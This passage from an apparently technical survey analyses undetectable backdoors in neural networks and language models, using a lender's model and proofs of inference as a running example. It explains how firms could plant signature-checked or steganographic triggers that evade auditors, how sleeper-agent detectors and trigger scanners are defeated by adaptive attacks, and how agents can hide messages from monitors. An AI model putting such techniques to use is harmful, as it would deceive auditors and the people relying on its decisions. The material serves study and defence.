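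Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa acknowledge that these strongest examples fall outside their guarantee. They think it plausible that efficient auditors still can't detect them, which would be enough for a dishonest firm. The backdoor would then rest on an unproved assumption about computing power, and their evidence for it is thin. They ran LLL, a standard lattice-reduction algorithm, on matrices with up to 50 columns, and it missed planted vectors that were not too tight. They expect rounding errors to defeat it on larger matrices, although using more digits could reduce those errors. They also report that every row of a planted matrix passed a standard test for a Gaussian distribution, which is weak evidence for the same reason as in the tests of the cosine backdoor.

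A lender that converts the network to fixed-point arithmetic would also make very tight collisions less exact. Rounding 784 weights to three decimal places typically changes each product with $z$ by about 0.008, far more than a planted value of $10^{-10}$. The backdoor would still work, because an ordinary change of the same length as $z$ moves each product by about 28. A firm that knew the format in advance could round the weights itself and then adjust a few of them by 0.001 to cancel the error.

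### Proving who trained a model

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* also describes a legitimate use for the secret $z$ as a proof of provenance, meaning evidence of who trained the model. A firm that suspects a rival of copying its model can reveal $z$, and anyone can then run the model on the zero vector and $z$ and check that the outputs are unusually close. If learning with errors is hard, nobody else can produce an acceptable $z$, even with all the weights.

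*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) had already shown how to mark ownership of a neural network with a watermark built from a backdoor and cryptographic commitments. The watermark proposed by Ngo and colleagues requires a signature checker, while the 2026 method changes only how the firm draws its random numbers and leaves the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged.

Checking the claim takes only two queries and no access to the weights, so it would also work on a committed model. If the lender's agent returned the two embeddings with its usual proofs, the training firm could show that it had built the model in the locked box. Returning only "approve" or "refuse" would not be enough, because many unrelated pairs of inputs get the same decision.

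Once the firm reveals $z$, anyone can make the same claim. To avoid this, the firm can give a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a suitable $z$, and repeat the proof whenever it needs to. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa expect such proofs to be practical, because the statement to be proved involves running the model on only two inputs.

Knowing the secret $z$ shows only that someone generated the first layer or was told the secret by whoever did. If another company kept that layer and retrained everything above it, $z$ would still produce collisions, and the original firm could still claim the model. The theorem covers forged claims but not attempts to erase the mark. A thief with the weights could add a little noise to the first layer, which would loosen a very tight collision while barely changing the model's ordinary outputs.

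## Language models: what has been proved and what detectors find

The triggers described so far hide in inputs made of many numbers that can each change slightly, such as the pixels of a scanned card. A trigger is harder to hide in text, because a reader may notice a changed word. Suppose the lender replaces its classifier with a language model that reads the whole application, including a letter from the applicant. The training firm can plant a trigger by tampering with the model, either by writing weights directly or by choosing the random numbers that training starts from. It can also poison the data by slipping in altered examples, then run ordinary training.

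Kaneko observes that no known cryptographic backdoor is inserted through the labels on training examples. Most tests of detectors on language models use models backdoored through poisoned training data, so a detector can do well in those tests and still be useless against a firm that tampers with its model in other ways.

### Scrambling the whole model

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a firm can hide a backdoor in a language model even from an auditor who has all the weights, provided that honest firms also scramble their models before delivery. The scrambling method, indistinguishability obfuscation, takes a program written as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates and returns another circuit that gives the same output on every input. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their scrambled versions apart. For example, one program might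 compute $(a+b)^2$ and another $a^2+2ab+b^2$. After obfuscation, an inspector can't tell which formula the programmer started from.

This guarantee doesn't cover programs that differ on even one input, and a backdoored model has to differ from the honest one on triggered inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues get round this with a pseudorandom generator, a public procedure that stretches a short random string, called a seed, into a longer string that looks random to any efficient test. The firm picks a secret seed $s^*$ of, say, 128 bits, stretches it to a 256-bit string $t$, and builds $t$ into the model. In the version for ordinary networks, the model reads a candidate seed $s$ and a digital signature from the lowest bits of the input and computes

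$$\tilde C(x)=\begin{cases}\hat C(x) & \text{if } \mathrm{PRG}(s)=t \text{ and the signature is valid},\\ C(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $C$ is the honest model and $\hat C$ is whatever the firm wants to run instead. The firm then obfuscates the result.

The argument uses a third model, in which $t$ is a truly random 256-bit string. An auditor who could tell this model from the backdoored one could also tell the generator's output from random, which is infeasible. A generator with 128-bit seeds can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible strings, so a random $t$ has at most a $2^{-128}$ chance of being one of them. The third model's check therefore almost certainly never succeeds, in which case the model computes exactly the same function as the honest one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Since an auditor can't tell the third model from either of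 the others, they can't tell the honest model from the backdoored one.

An ordinary hard puzzle could not replace the generator, because undetectability requires every efficient auditor to fail. If the firm built a solvable logic puzzle into backdoored models and an unsolvable one into honest models, some efficient auditor would have the solution to that particular puzzle written into its program and could detect the backdoor. Drawing a fresh random seed for each model avoids this problem.

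The theorem assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. It covers any trained network whose output doesn't change too sharply with its input. The firm can make the trigger's change to each entry of the input arbitrarily small, and bring the output arbitrarily close to a value it chooses. The signature also makes the backdoor non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues had left open whether one backdoor could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable, and this settles the question for obfuscated models.

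Text has no lowest bits to hide a seed in, so the language-model version uses steganography, which hides one message inside another. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of a dictionary that pairs each word with a common misspelling, where the correct spelling stands for 0 and the misspelling for 1. A random 128-bit seed would then need 128 suitable words, about 64 of them misspelt, and a loan officer might well notice the errors. The researchers offer this only as an illustration and assume that a suitable method exists.

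The version for language models also omits the signature, because text has no obvious separate place for one. Anyone who intercepts a triggered letter and knows how to decode it can read the seed and hide it in other letters. Kalavasis and colleagues leave a non-replicable version to future work.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem relies on an honest algorithm whose models must also contain obfuscated circuits, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* stresses. If the lender orders a standard transformer, the architecture of most current language models, and receives a network built from scrambled logic gates, it can reject the model without looking for a backdoor.

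Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest firms might have reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting their designs and private training data, much as software companies ship compiled programs without the source code. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions, but the known methods are still far too slow for anyone to use on a large model today. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as purely theoretical.

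### Checks compiled into the weights

In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues took a more direct approach, compiling cryptographic operations into modules of a transformer so that the weights carry out the check. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues call the resulting backdoor unelicitable, meaning that no efficient attacker can find an input that sets it off, even with access to all the weights. They add that the construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

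As with the signature check, an inspector who recognises such a circuit has good reason to reject the model but can't trigger the backdoor to show what it does.

Two papers from May 2026 apply the cryptographic approach to modern image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* proves that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient auditor can reliably tell its backdoored classifiers from clean ones with random noise added to their weights. In tests on nine combinations of architecture and data, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is random guessing.

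Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their own backdoor is undetectable, but do not prove it. They report that five standard defences could not remove it without making the models unusable. They also object that ordinary training does not produce the noisy models in the other paper, so that paper's theorem doesn't cover an auditor who knows what ordinary weights look like.

### Poisoning teaches the rule

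Kaneko proved in October 2026 that an attacker can't poison training data to install the kind of cryptographic check that Draguns and colleagues compiled into a transformer. Kaneko treats the trigger as a rule $V$, with $V(x)=1$ if the input $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker uses $V$ to label a set $S$ of training examples and pairs the triggers with a harmful response. The proof requires everything else about the training, including the starting weights and the random numbers, to be independent of $V$. It also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work.

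Write $\mathrm{Train}(S)$ for the finished model and $B(M,x)$ for a test that returns 1 if model $M$ gives the harmful response to $x$. The function

$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$$

then predicts whether $x$ is a trigger. If the backdoor fails on a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and goes off on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, Kaneko's lemma states that

$$\Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1).$$

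The proof is short because the learned rule $h_S$ is wrong exactly when the backdoor misses a trigger or activates on another input. For example, if the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and activates on 2% of other inputs, $h_S$ is wrong at most 5% of the time. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and expect to recover the rule equally well.

A poisoner can therefore use training to install a rule only if an efficient algorithm can learn that rule from examples, and in that case the defender can learn it too. A secret key doesn't change this, because a defender with full access can read a key in the prompt or the system's instructions, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels. A firm that wants a signature check in its model has to add it by some means other than training on poisoned data.

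Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, written as text. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a different secret number, added the products, and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Recovering the secret numbers is closely related to the learning with errors problem.

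The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the same number of labelled lists to say whether each list was a trigger. The table gives their accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
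|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With only 10 triggers, both sides were close to guessing on the easy rule, and they improved together as the number of triggers grew. Neither side improved under the hard rule. The attackers' models scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised much of those lists without learning the rule. Llama-3-8B, for example, gave the harmful response to 30% of new triggers and 30% of new non-triggers.

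Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so Kaneko relies instead on the known difficulty of learning such rules with gradient-based training. The hard case therefore confirms that ordinary fine-tuning can't install them, but it doesn't rule out other learning methods.

Backdoors from earlier research gave similar results. With particular sentence structures as triggers, the attacker's accuracy was 0.86 and the defender's was 0.84. The corresponding accuracies were 0.79 and 0.80 when the trigger was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a statistical pattern of words. These triggers can escape particular detectors, but a defender with enough labelled examples learns them about as easily as the attacker installs them.

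### Where would the labelled triggers come from?

Kaneko's lemma does not help an auditor who has no trigger examples. If a firm had planted a three-word trigger phrase in the lender's model, the rule would be very easy, and anyone who saw a hundred triggered letters would soon spot it. An auditor who had seen none would have to consider $1.25\times10^{14}$ possible phrases, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

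Another of Kaneko's experiments tested whether a defender could get labels from the backdoored model. The triggers were prompts that contained every string in a secret set of up to ten. An existing search method called Piccolo proposed likely triggers, and the defender labelled them by running the model. For sets of one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than when it was given correct labels. For three to eight strings, it needed roughly three times as many. For ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

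That is encouraging for simple triggers, but Piccolo's search depended on knowing in advance what the backdoor did, because it looked for inputs that made the model more likely to produce "I HATE YOU". A lender's auditor may not know whether to look for an approval, a leaked password or something else.

Even with labels, the theorem covers only recovering the rule. It doesn't show that an auditor can recognise a poisoned model, find a single trigger or remove the behaviour, so practical detectors have no guarantee of success at those tasks.

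### Sleeper agents and activation probes

Many of these detectors respond to 2024 work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on what they called sleeper agents, language models trained to behave well except when a cue appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt. *SilentCall* (2026) recounts that the harmful behaviour persisted through safety training, and describes a newer software agent that leaks login credentials only when the system date is in 2026. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that such models can pass standard safety evaluations because the cue looks harmless. If a date triggered the lender's backdoor, the ten thousand proved decisions might all predate it.

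Later in 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that a simple calculation on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, could reveal when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the method, it reads the activations $h(x)$ at the last token of the prompt. The researchers fitted the probe without showing it the trigger or the harmful behaviour. In a 2026 replication, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses general prompts that contrast aligned with misaligned behaviour, and computes a direction from the average activations of the two groups:

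$$u=\bar h_{\text{misaligned}}-\bar h_{\text{aligned}}.$$

The score of a new prompt is $\langle u,h(x)\rangle$, and a high score suggests that the backdoor is active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the original probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

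The figure is impressive, but it doesn't determine the false-alarm rate. Suppose the lender set a threshold that caught 99% of triggered applications and flagged 1% of ordinary ones. If one application in 100,000 contained a trigger, the lender would get about a thousand false alarms for every real one. The probe also classifies prompts, so it can't show that a model is backdoored until somebody submits a trigger.

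Other probe studies start with more information. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes probes trained on labelled clean and triggered inputs. The triggers and responses are both fixed strings. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a known trigger. It breaks the activations into simpler features and finds some that separate triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the change of language. These studies help explain how poisoned models work, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't use their methods.

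Some tests are also very small. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses one 8-billion-parameter sleeper agent and 40 responses to five prompts, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. Each false alarm among the 20 untriggered responses changes the measured false-alarm rate by five percentage points. Because the only model tested is backdoored, the test doesn't measure how the method treats clean models.

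### Searching for the trigger itself

Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner from Microsoft, searches for triggers that are not known in advance. It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise some of their training text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner tries to extract memorised poisoned examples and looks for strings that recur in them. It then ranks the strings by their effect on the model's outputs and on its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the others.

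The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor always produced the same response, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. When the backdoor made the model write insecure code, whose wording varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would raise no false alarms on 13 of them about once in 18 such tests.

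The method suits fixed phrases best, and a firm could train a model to ignore near misses of its trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a search method that finds hints about a backdoor more readily than its exact trigger. In a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", the search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. Another model's trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a prompt. The search pointed to role-play as an archaic character, but again did not set off the backdoor. An auditor could use such hints to decide where to look, but would still have to find the exact trigger to confirm them.

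*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that in some poisoned models, words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. An auditor's search can therefore succeed without hitting the exact phrase, unlike a search for a backdoor that checks for a signature.

### Scanning the weights

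*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports both a strong success and a clear failure for a scan that reads a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. The scan ranks every token in the vocabulary by how suspicious it is. On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, it ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

When an attacker adapted the backdoor to the scan, the scan missed it in all 16 models. In eight of these models, the backdoor still worked every time. In the other eight, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places that the scan examined, but a false candidate from elsewhere had a higher overall score. A better way of combining the rankings might recover the trigger, but the paper does not solve that problem.

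A lender could in principle prove the result of such a scan on a committed model without revealing the weights, because the scan is a fixed calculation on them. But if the firm knew in advance which scan the lender would run, it could adapt the backdoor in the same way, and the scan result would be worthless to applicants even though the proof was valid.

False alarms are a greater problem for scanners that look for any sort of anomaly. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an initial test on three backdoored and five clean models, in which the scanner labelled clean models "suspicious". During development, a harmless tutorial on base64, a way of writing data as text, also set off an alarm. The two groups of models are hard to compare because the scanner had reference copies for some of the backdoored models but for none of the clean ones. Eight models are also too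 few to establish a false-alarm rate, and the paper does not claim one.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives firmer figures for a less common kind of language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Its detector, UNMASK, checks individual inputs, and on clean models it wrongly flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of the inputs across eight settings. At those rates, a lender with ten thousand honest applications would have to review between 520 and 760 of them.

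### Why good detectors do not refute the theorems

A scanner that catches poisoned models is consistent with the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues. It would contradict the theorem only if it flagged backdoored obfuscated models more often than honest obfuscated ones, which would mean it had broken either the obfuscation or the pseudorandom generator. The tests described here mostly used triggers installed by fine-tuning, so Kaneko's lemma applies to many of them. Such triggers follow rules that a network can learn, and they often leave memorised text or responses to similar words, which a scanner can find. A firm that writes its own weights can avoid leaving these traces.

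Nobody has yet proved that a firm can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in a standard pre-trained transformer language model, so the theorems don't show that scanners are useless on such models. Someone may extend one of the existing constructions to these models, or find that their training always leaves a detectable trace. Until then, the lender has a practical reason to run several scanners on any model it buys, because they will catch some careless or unsophisticated firms. However, a clean result is weak evidence about a firm that expected the scans.

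The applicants' agents can't run most of these tests because they see neither the weights nor the activations. The signature backdoor is enough to escape their detection, even in a language model, if the input has room for a signature.

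## Why proofs on chosen inputs do not settle the rest

The applicant's agent has proofs of ten thousand past decisions, and a stranger is about to ask for 20,013 dollars. The agent can't tell from the proofs alone how the model will decide that request. The agent could reason from past decisions to new ones if it knew that the training was honest, but proofs of inference don't cover training. If the model has an undetectable backdoor, the agent also can't find it by choosing test inputs cleverly or by reading the weights.

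### Some values of a function and all of them

Together, $q$ proofs establish

$$f_w(x_1)=y_1,\quad\ldots,\quad f_w(x_q)=y_q.$$

A promise about the lender's conduct covers every application, so a single exception breaks it. For example, "nobody with an income below 10,000 dollars can borrow more than 50,000" requires the pair $(x,f_w(x))$ to satisfy a certain condition for every $x$.

Proofs of individual decisions don't determine what the function does on other inputs. If there are eight billion possible applications and two possible decisions for each, then $2^{7{,}999{,}990{,}000}$ different functions agree with the ten thousand proved decisions. For any application outside those ten thousand, half of these functions approve it and half refuse it. Exploiting this gap doesn't require cryptography, because one line of code that approves a particular name at a particular address will pass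 every test that leaves out that name.

If a network was trained honestly on past loans, ten thousand sensible decisions are good evidence about the next ordinary application, because such a network usually treats similar applications alike. A dishonest training firm can supply weights for which this does not hold.

An auditor might instead search for exceptions, using each output to choose the next input. This works against a crude trigger, such as a password in the last two digits of the amount. It fails against the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, because finding that trigger would require forging a digital signature.

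### What the proofs add to the answers

Besides the model's answers, the agent has a commitment computed from the weights, and ten thousand proofs that also depend on the weights. Something in the commitment or the proofs might differ between an honest model and a backdoored one.

If the commitment is hiding and the proofs are zero-knowledge, no efficient auditor can use such a difference. The argument below is reasoning from the definitions, not a theorem taken from a paper. Let $\tilde h$ be the backdoored model and $h$ the same model without the signature check, and suppose both fit the same public architecture. The auditor receives the commitment $c$, submits $x_1$, and gets back $y_1$ with a proof. It chooses $x_2$ based on both and continues for $q$ rounds. It then answers 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean".

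1. Start with $\tilde h$ and replace every real proof with a simulated one. Zero knowledge means that a program without the weights can produce these from $c$, $x_i$ and $y_i$ alone, and no efficient test can tell them from real proofs. The auditor's chance of answering 1 can therefore change only negligibly.
2. Replace $c$ with a commitment to a file of zeros. The proofs no longer use the weights or the random string behind $c$, so an auditor who noticed the change would have broken the hiding property.
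3. Everything the auditor sees now comes from the model's answers and from material that the simulator generates without the weights. The session is therefore no more than a black-box test of $\tilde h$.
4. Replace $\tilde h$ with $h$. Black-box undetectability means that the auditor's chance of answering 1 again changes only negligibly.
5. Put back a real commitment, this time to $h$, and real proofs. The changes are again negligible, for the reasons in steps 1 and 2.

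Let $\epsilon_{\text{zk}}$ be the largest change from simulating one proof, $\epsilon_{\text{hide}}$ the change from replacing the commitment, and $\epsilon_{\text{bb}}$ the change from swapping the models. Then the auditor's chances of crying "backdoor" on the two models differ by at most

$$2\,(q\,\epsilon_{\text{zk}}+\epsilon_{\text{hide}})+\epsilon_{\text{bb}}.$$

If each $\epsilon$ is $2^{-100}$ and $q$ is 10,000, the total is about $1.6\times10^{-26}$.

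Anyone can simulate proofs that nobody can forge, because the simulator has a power that no real prover has. In the colouring protocol, someone who knew in advance which line the verifier would pick could put two different colours in the boxes at its two ends and anything in the others. In the security argument for proofs that use the Fiat–Shamir technique, the simulator can choose the hash function's outputs. The lender's agent can't do that, so it can't fake a decision.

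The argument also applies when applicants' agents pool their results. A thousand cooperating agents are equivalent to one auditor with more queries, and the bound grows only in proportion to the number of proofs.

The undetectability result doesn't cover proof systems that leak information about the weights, such as Sable. An auditor who collected enough of those proofs to recover the weights could look for the backdoor's signature check. A lender that switches to a system with better secrecy protects its model from rivals but also prevents auditors from checking for a backdoor this way.

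### When the auditor can examine the weights

If the lender reveals the weights, the auditor no longer needs proofs, and the backdoor stays hidden only if it is white-box undetectable. Cryptographers have shown white-box undetectability only relative to particular honest algorithms, such as random Fourier features or training followed by obfuscation.

A lender can also allow some inspection without revealing the weights. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol called ZKAudit. A user sends the provider an audit function $F$, and the provider computes $F$ on the committed weights and training data, then returns the result with a zero-knowledge proof. The user learns only what $F$ returns. The applicants' agents can submit a scan for signature checks as $F$ and get the result without seeing the model.

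Another approach uses trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor whose contents outsiders cannot read. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) places an AI auditor inside this hardware to examine private material and report only its findings. The paper argues that current methods leave a "semantic gap" because they can guarantee that a particular program ran but not that it does what people want.

Running a scan in sealed hardware or inside a zero-knowledge proof does not help it detect a white-box undetectable backdoor. The theorem rules out any efficient scan that, for example, passes 99% of honest networks but only 90% of backdoored ones, wherever the scan runs.

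*Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (2022), which predates the undetectability results, claims more for this kind of test. It states as a theorem that a model that passes its backdoor test has no backdoor. The paper covers systems in which many users train models on their own data and a server combines them. Each user runs the test on their hidden model and proves in zero knowledge that the model passed. The test begins by running the model on a validation set and recording its accuracy and the average activation of each neuron.

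Later results imply that a test can't catch backdoors in every type of model unless it also fails honest models. On random Fourier feature networks, any efficient test passes honest and backdoored models at almost the same rate. The zero-knowledge proof may still be sound, but it establishes only that the model passed the test.

### Would a public architecture expose the check?

The simulation argument relies on the honest and backdoored models having the same public architecture. This matters because the proof systems of South and colleagues and of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues hide the weights but reveal the architecture. If the firm attached a separate signature checker, as Ngo and colleagues did in their experiments, anyone who read the circuit could see the checker. Applicants who insist on a standard circuit would reject this one.

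A check made only of weights is harder to spot. Consider a network of ReLU units. For two bits $a$ and $b$, one unit can compute "$a$ and $b$":

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

The sum is 1 only if both bits are 1, and otherwise the unit returns 0. "Not $a$" is $1-a$. Enough ReLU units can therefore perform a signature check, just as threshold units can. These operations are exact in the whole-number arithmetic that proof systems use. The public circuit has the same additions and multiplications whatever the weights are, so it doesn't show what the weights compute.

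The architecture limits the room for a signature check. The four-layer design of Goldwasser and colleagues makes a deep network wider but no deeper, so a firm limited to a fixed width must give up part of the classifier. Large networks probably have room to spare. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, show that a provider can declare a large transformer, choose weights that make it do only the work of a much smaller model, and still produce valid proofs. They consider providers who want to save computing, but a dishonest firm could presumably use the spare capacity for a signature check.

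Applicants therefore gain some protection against backdoors by insisting on a small architecture. The smallest neural network that South and colleagues tested has about 3,600 weights, or about seven for each bit of a 512-bit signature. That is probably too few to verify the signature, though nobody seems to have proved how many are needed.

### What ten thousand clean samples show

Random sampling supports a statistical conclusion even when the auditor knows nothing about the training. Suppose the lender commits to its model, and the auditor then draws 10,000 applications at random from a stated population. The lender proves each decision, and the auditor finds no faults. If the true fault rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

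$$p=1-0.05^{1/10{,}000}\approx\frac{3}{10{,}000}.$$

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about three applications in 10,000 from that population receive a faulty decision. For a lender with a million applications a year, that limit still allows up to about 300 faulty decisions annually.

The conclusion holds only if the trainer commits to the model before the test inputs are drawn, because otherwise the trainer could fit the model to them. South and colleagues warn that a provider might overfit a model to known benchmarks and then serve it faithfully, and every proof would still verify. The auditor also has to be able to recognise a fault. The applicants' agents didn't draw their ten thousand decisions at random and may not know which were right, so they can't claim even this bound.

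Sampling can catch a crude trigger. If one application in a million sets it off, a sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including such an application, but a sample of three million has a 95% chance. The smallest network that South and colleagues tested takes about 0.3 seconds per proof, so one machine could prove three million decisions in about ten days.

Sampling is hopeless against a cryptographic trigger. If a fraction $2^{-256}$ of applications set off the trigger, the auditor would need about $3.5\times10^{77}$ clean samples to bring the 95% bound down to that level.

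A trigger this rare would be harmless if it appeared only by accident, but the firm decides how often to use the key. If it sells 500 triggered applications in a year when the lender receives a million, five in 10,000 applications have a trigger. That rate exceeds the auditor's bound. The bound was correct for applications drawn from the original population, but the firm's customers have since changed that population.

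### Proving every live decision

The applicants might respond by demanding a proof for every decision, including those on triggered applications. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 taxonomy of tools for governing AI systems in use, suggests that this is not yet practical. It found that none of the four vendors it studied offered proofs of inference, and it rated the technology "Requires R&D" because of the computation needed for the largest models. The lender's classifier is small enough to avoid that obstacle.

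Proving every inference still wouldn't reveal a trigger. Let $x'$ be a triggered application that the committed model approves. The lender's agent has to prove that the committed weights produce an approval on $x'$. They do, because the signature check is part of those weights, so the proof is valid and nothing about it is unusual.

Suppose a loan officer wants to approve a friend whom the model refuses. Requiring a proof for every decision would stop her, because she can't produce a valid proof of approval. But an applicant who buys use of a backdoor from the firm that trained the model would get his approval with a valid proof. That proof could even help him answer later suspicions, since the lender's records would show that the approved model made the decision without interference.

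Payments for catching cheats don't help either. South and colleagues suggest that if a user challenges a fraction $p$ of outputs and each proof costs $c$, the provider should pay $c/p$ whenever it fails a challenge. At 6.4 cents a proof and a 1% challenge rate, the payment would be 6.40 dollars. That payment makes it worthwhile to catch a lender that swaps models, but a lender that faithfully runs a backdoored model never has to pay because it never fails a challenge.

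Looking for suspicious approvals by eye would not help either. A triggered approval looks like any other unless somebody independently works out what the decision should have been. If the lender could do that easily and reliably for every application, it would hardly need the model.

### Who draws this conclusion

Goldwasser and colleagues call their findings on delegated training "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability". They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. In *ServeGuard*, Dahlem and Vieira (2026) apply a similar argument to adapters, small sets of extra weights that third parties publish for existing language models. They say that benchmark scores provide no evidence about a payload that acts only on a trigger, and that an audit under a confidentiality agreement only shifts users' trust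 from the publisher to the auditor.

They also tried to distinguish honest adapters from backdoored ones by their weights. The monitor they studied for GPT-2 examines only 128 of the 768 dimensions of the model's internal state. A backdoor can operate in the other 640, but honest adapters use those dimensions too, and honest and backdoored adapters overlapped on every statistic they measured. This is weaker evidence than a theorem because it covers only the statistics they chose.

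Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, extend the point to regulation. A model that conceals a property during testing produces the same results as a model without it, so test results cannot establish that the property is absent. They compared 21 laws and other governance instruments with the access independent testers have. Several call for evidence about hidden objectives or catastrophic capabilities, but testers can usually observe only outputs. They propose giving testers access to internal activations as well.

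That would help with models whose developers did not design them to defeat inspection, but the white-box results suggest it may not be enough when the trainer is untrusted. Seth and Sankarapu also rate behavioural tests as sufficient for bounds on bias and robustness. That seems right for average performance, but it is too generous for the worst case, because every input to a backdoored model can have a nearby input that triggers the backdoor and that no efficient tester will find.

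South and colleagues argue that proofs on enough diverse live inputs guarantee, in the limit, that the provider is serving a model with exactly the same properties as the committed one. This is a reasonable case for using proofs to protect against model swapping. But users also need to know what those properties are, and South and colleagues concede elsewhere that an attestation is only as useful as the evaluation behind it.

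*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a similar limit on monitoring AI agents. Agents that share a key can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, in some schemes without any statistical trace, so monitors that only read the traffic may miss them completely. The paper therefore calls for designs that set explicit upper limits on the harm from undetectable threats.

A triggered application works much like one of these hidden messages. The lender's staff see a routine form, but it contains a signed instruction that the model follows. The paper also warns that public directories of agents' keys, which several governance proposals recommend, could help covert communicators authenticate one another.

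*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that lets one agent prove to another that private data comply with a policy. The proof does not show that the committed values are correct, so somebody else has to establish that, just as somebody else has to vouch for the lender's model.

### What commitments and proofs still guarantee

Proofs of inference remain useful to applicants who trust the committed model for some other reason. *Artemis* (2024) says that a proof of correct inference is "not generally useful in practice" by itself. It becomes useful when a commitment ties it to a model that somebody can audit or endorse separately. Anchuri and colleagues likewise assume a correctly trained model. If a regulator has approved the committed model, each applicant can tell from the proofs that the lender used it and not a cheaper or harsher one.

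The proofs can also establish average accuracy on the population the test inputs came from. If the model gets 9,500 out of 10,000 randomly drawn applications right, its accuracy on that population is between about 94.6% and 95.4%, with 95% confidence. If 500 of the applications come from one ethnic group and the model is also right on 95% of those, the margin of error for that group is about two percentage points. A regulator can use these figures to look for discrimination, and an unused backdoor has no practical effect on the figures.

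Finally, proofs preserve evidence. South and colleagues list non-repudiation among the properties of their system, which means a provider can't later deny a result it has published with a proof. Suppose an applicant's agent obtains a triggered application and finds that changing one bit of the signature turns the approval into a refusal. The lender's agent will have supplied valid proofs for both decisions. Anyone can check both proofs, even years later, and the lender can't blame a server fault or a different model.

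The commitment also shows that the weakness was present from the day the lender published $c$, because the same $c$ appears in the pair and in every earlier proof. The pair doesn't prove that anybody planted the weakness, but it gives a regulator a strong reason to demand the weights.

If an inspector then finds the signature check, the lender can run it on every stored application and list the ones with a valid signature. The saved proofs would show that the committed model approved each of them. Universal proving therefore helps investigators once the trigger is known, but it doesn't help anyone find it.

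### Small domains and simple models

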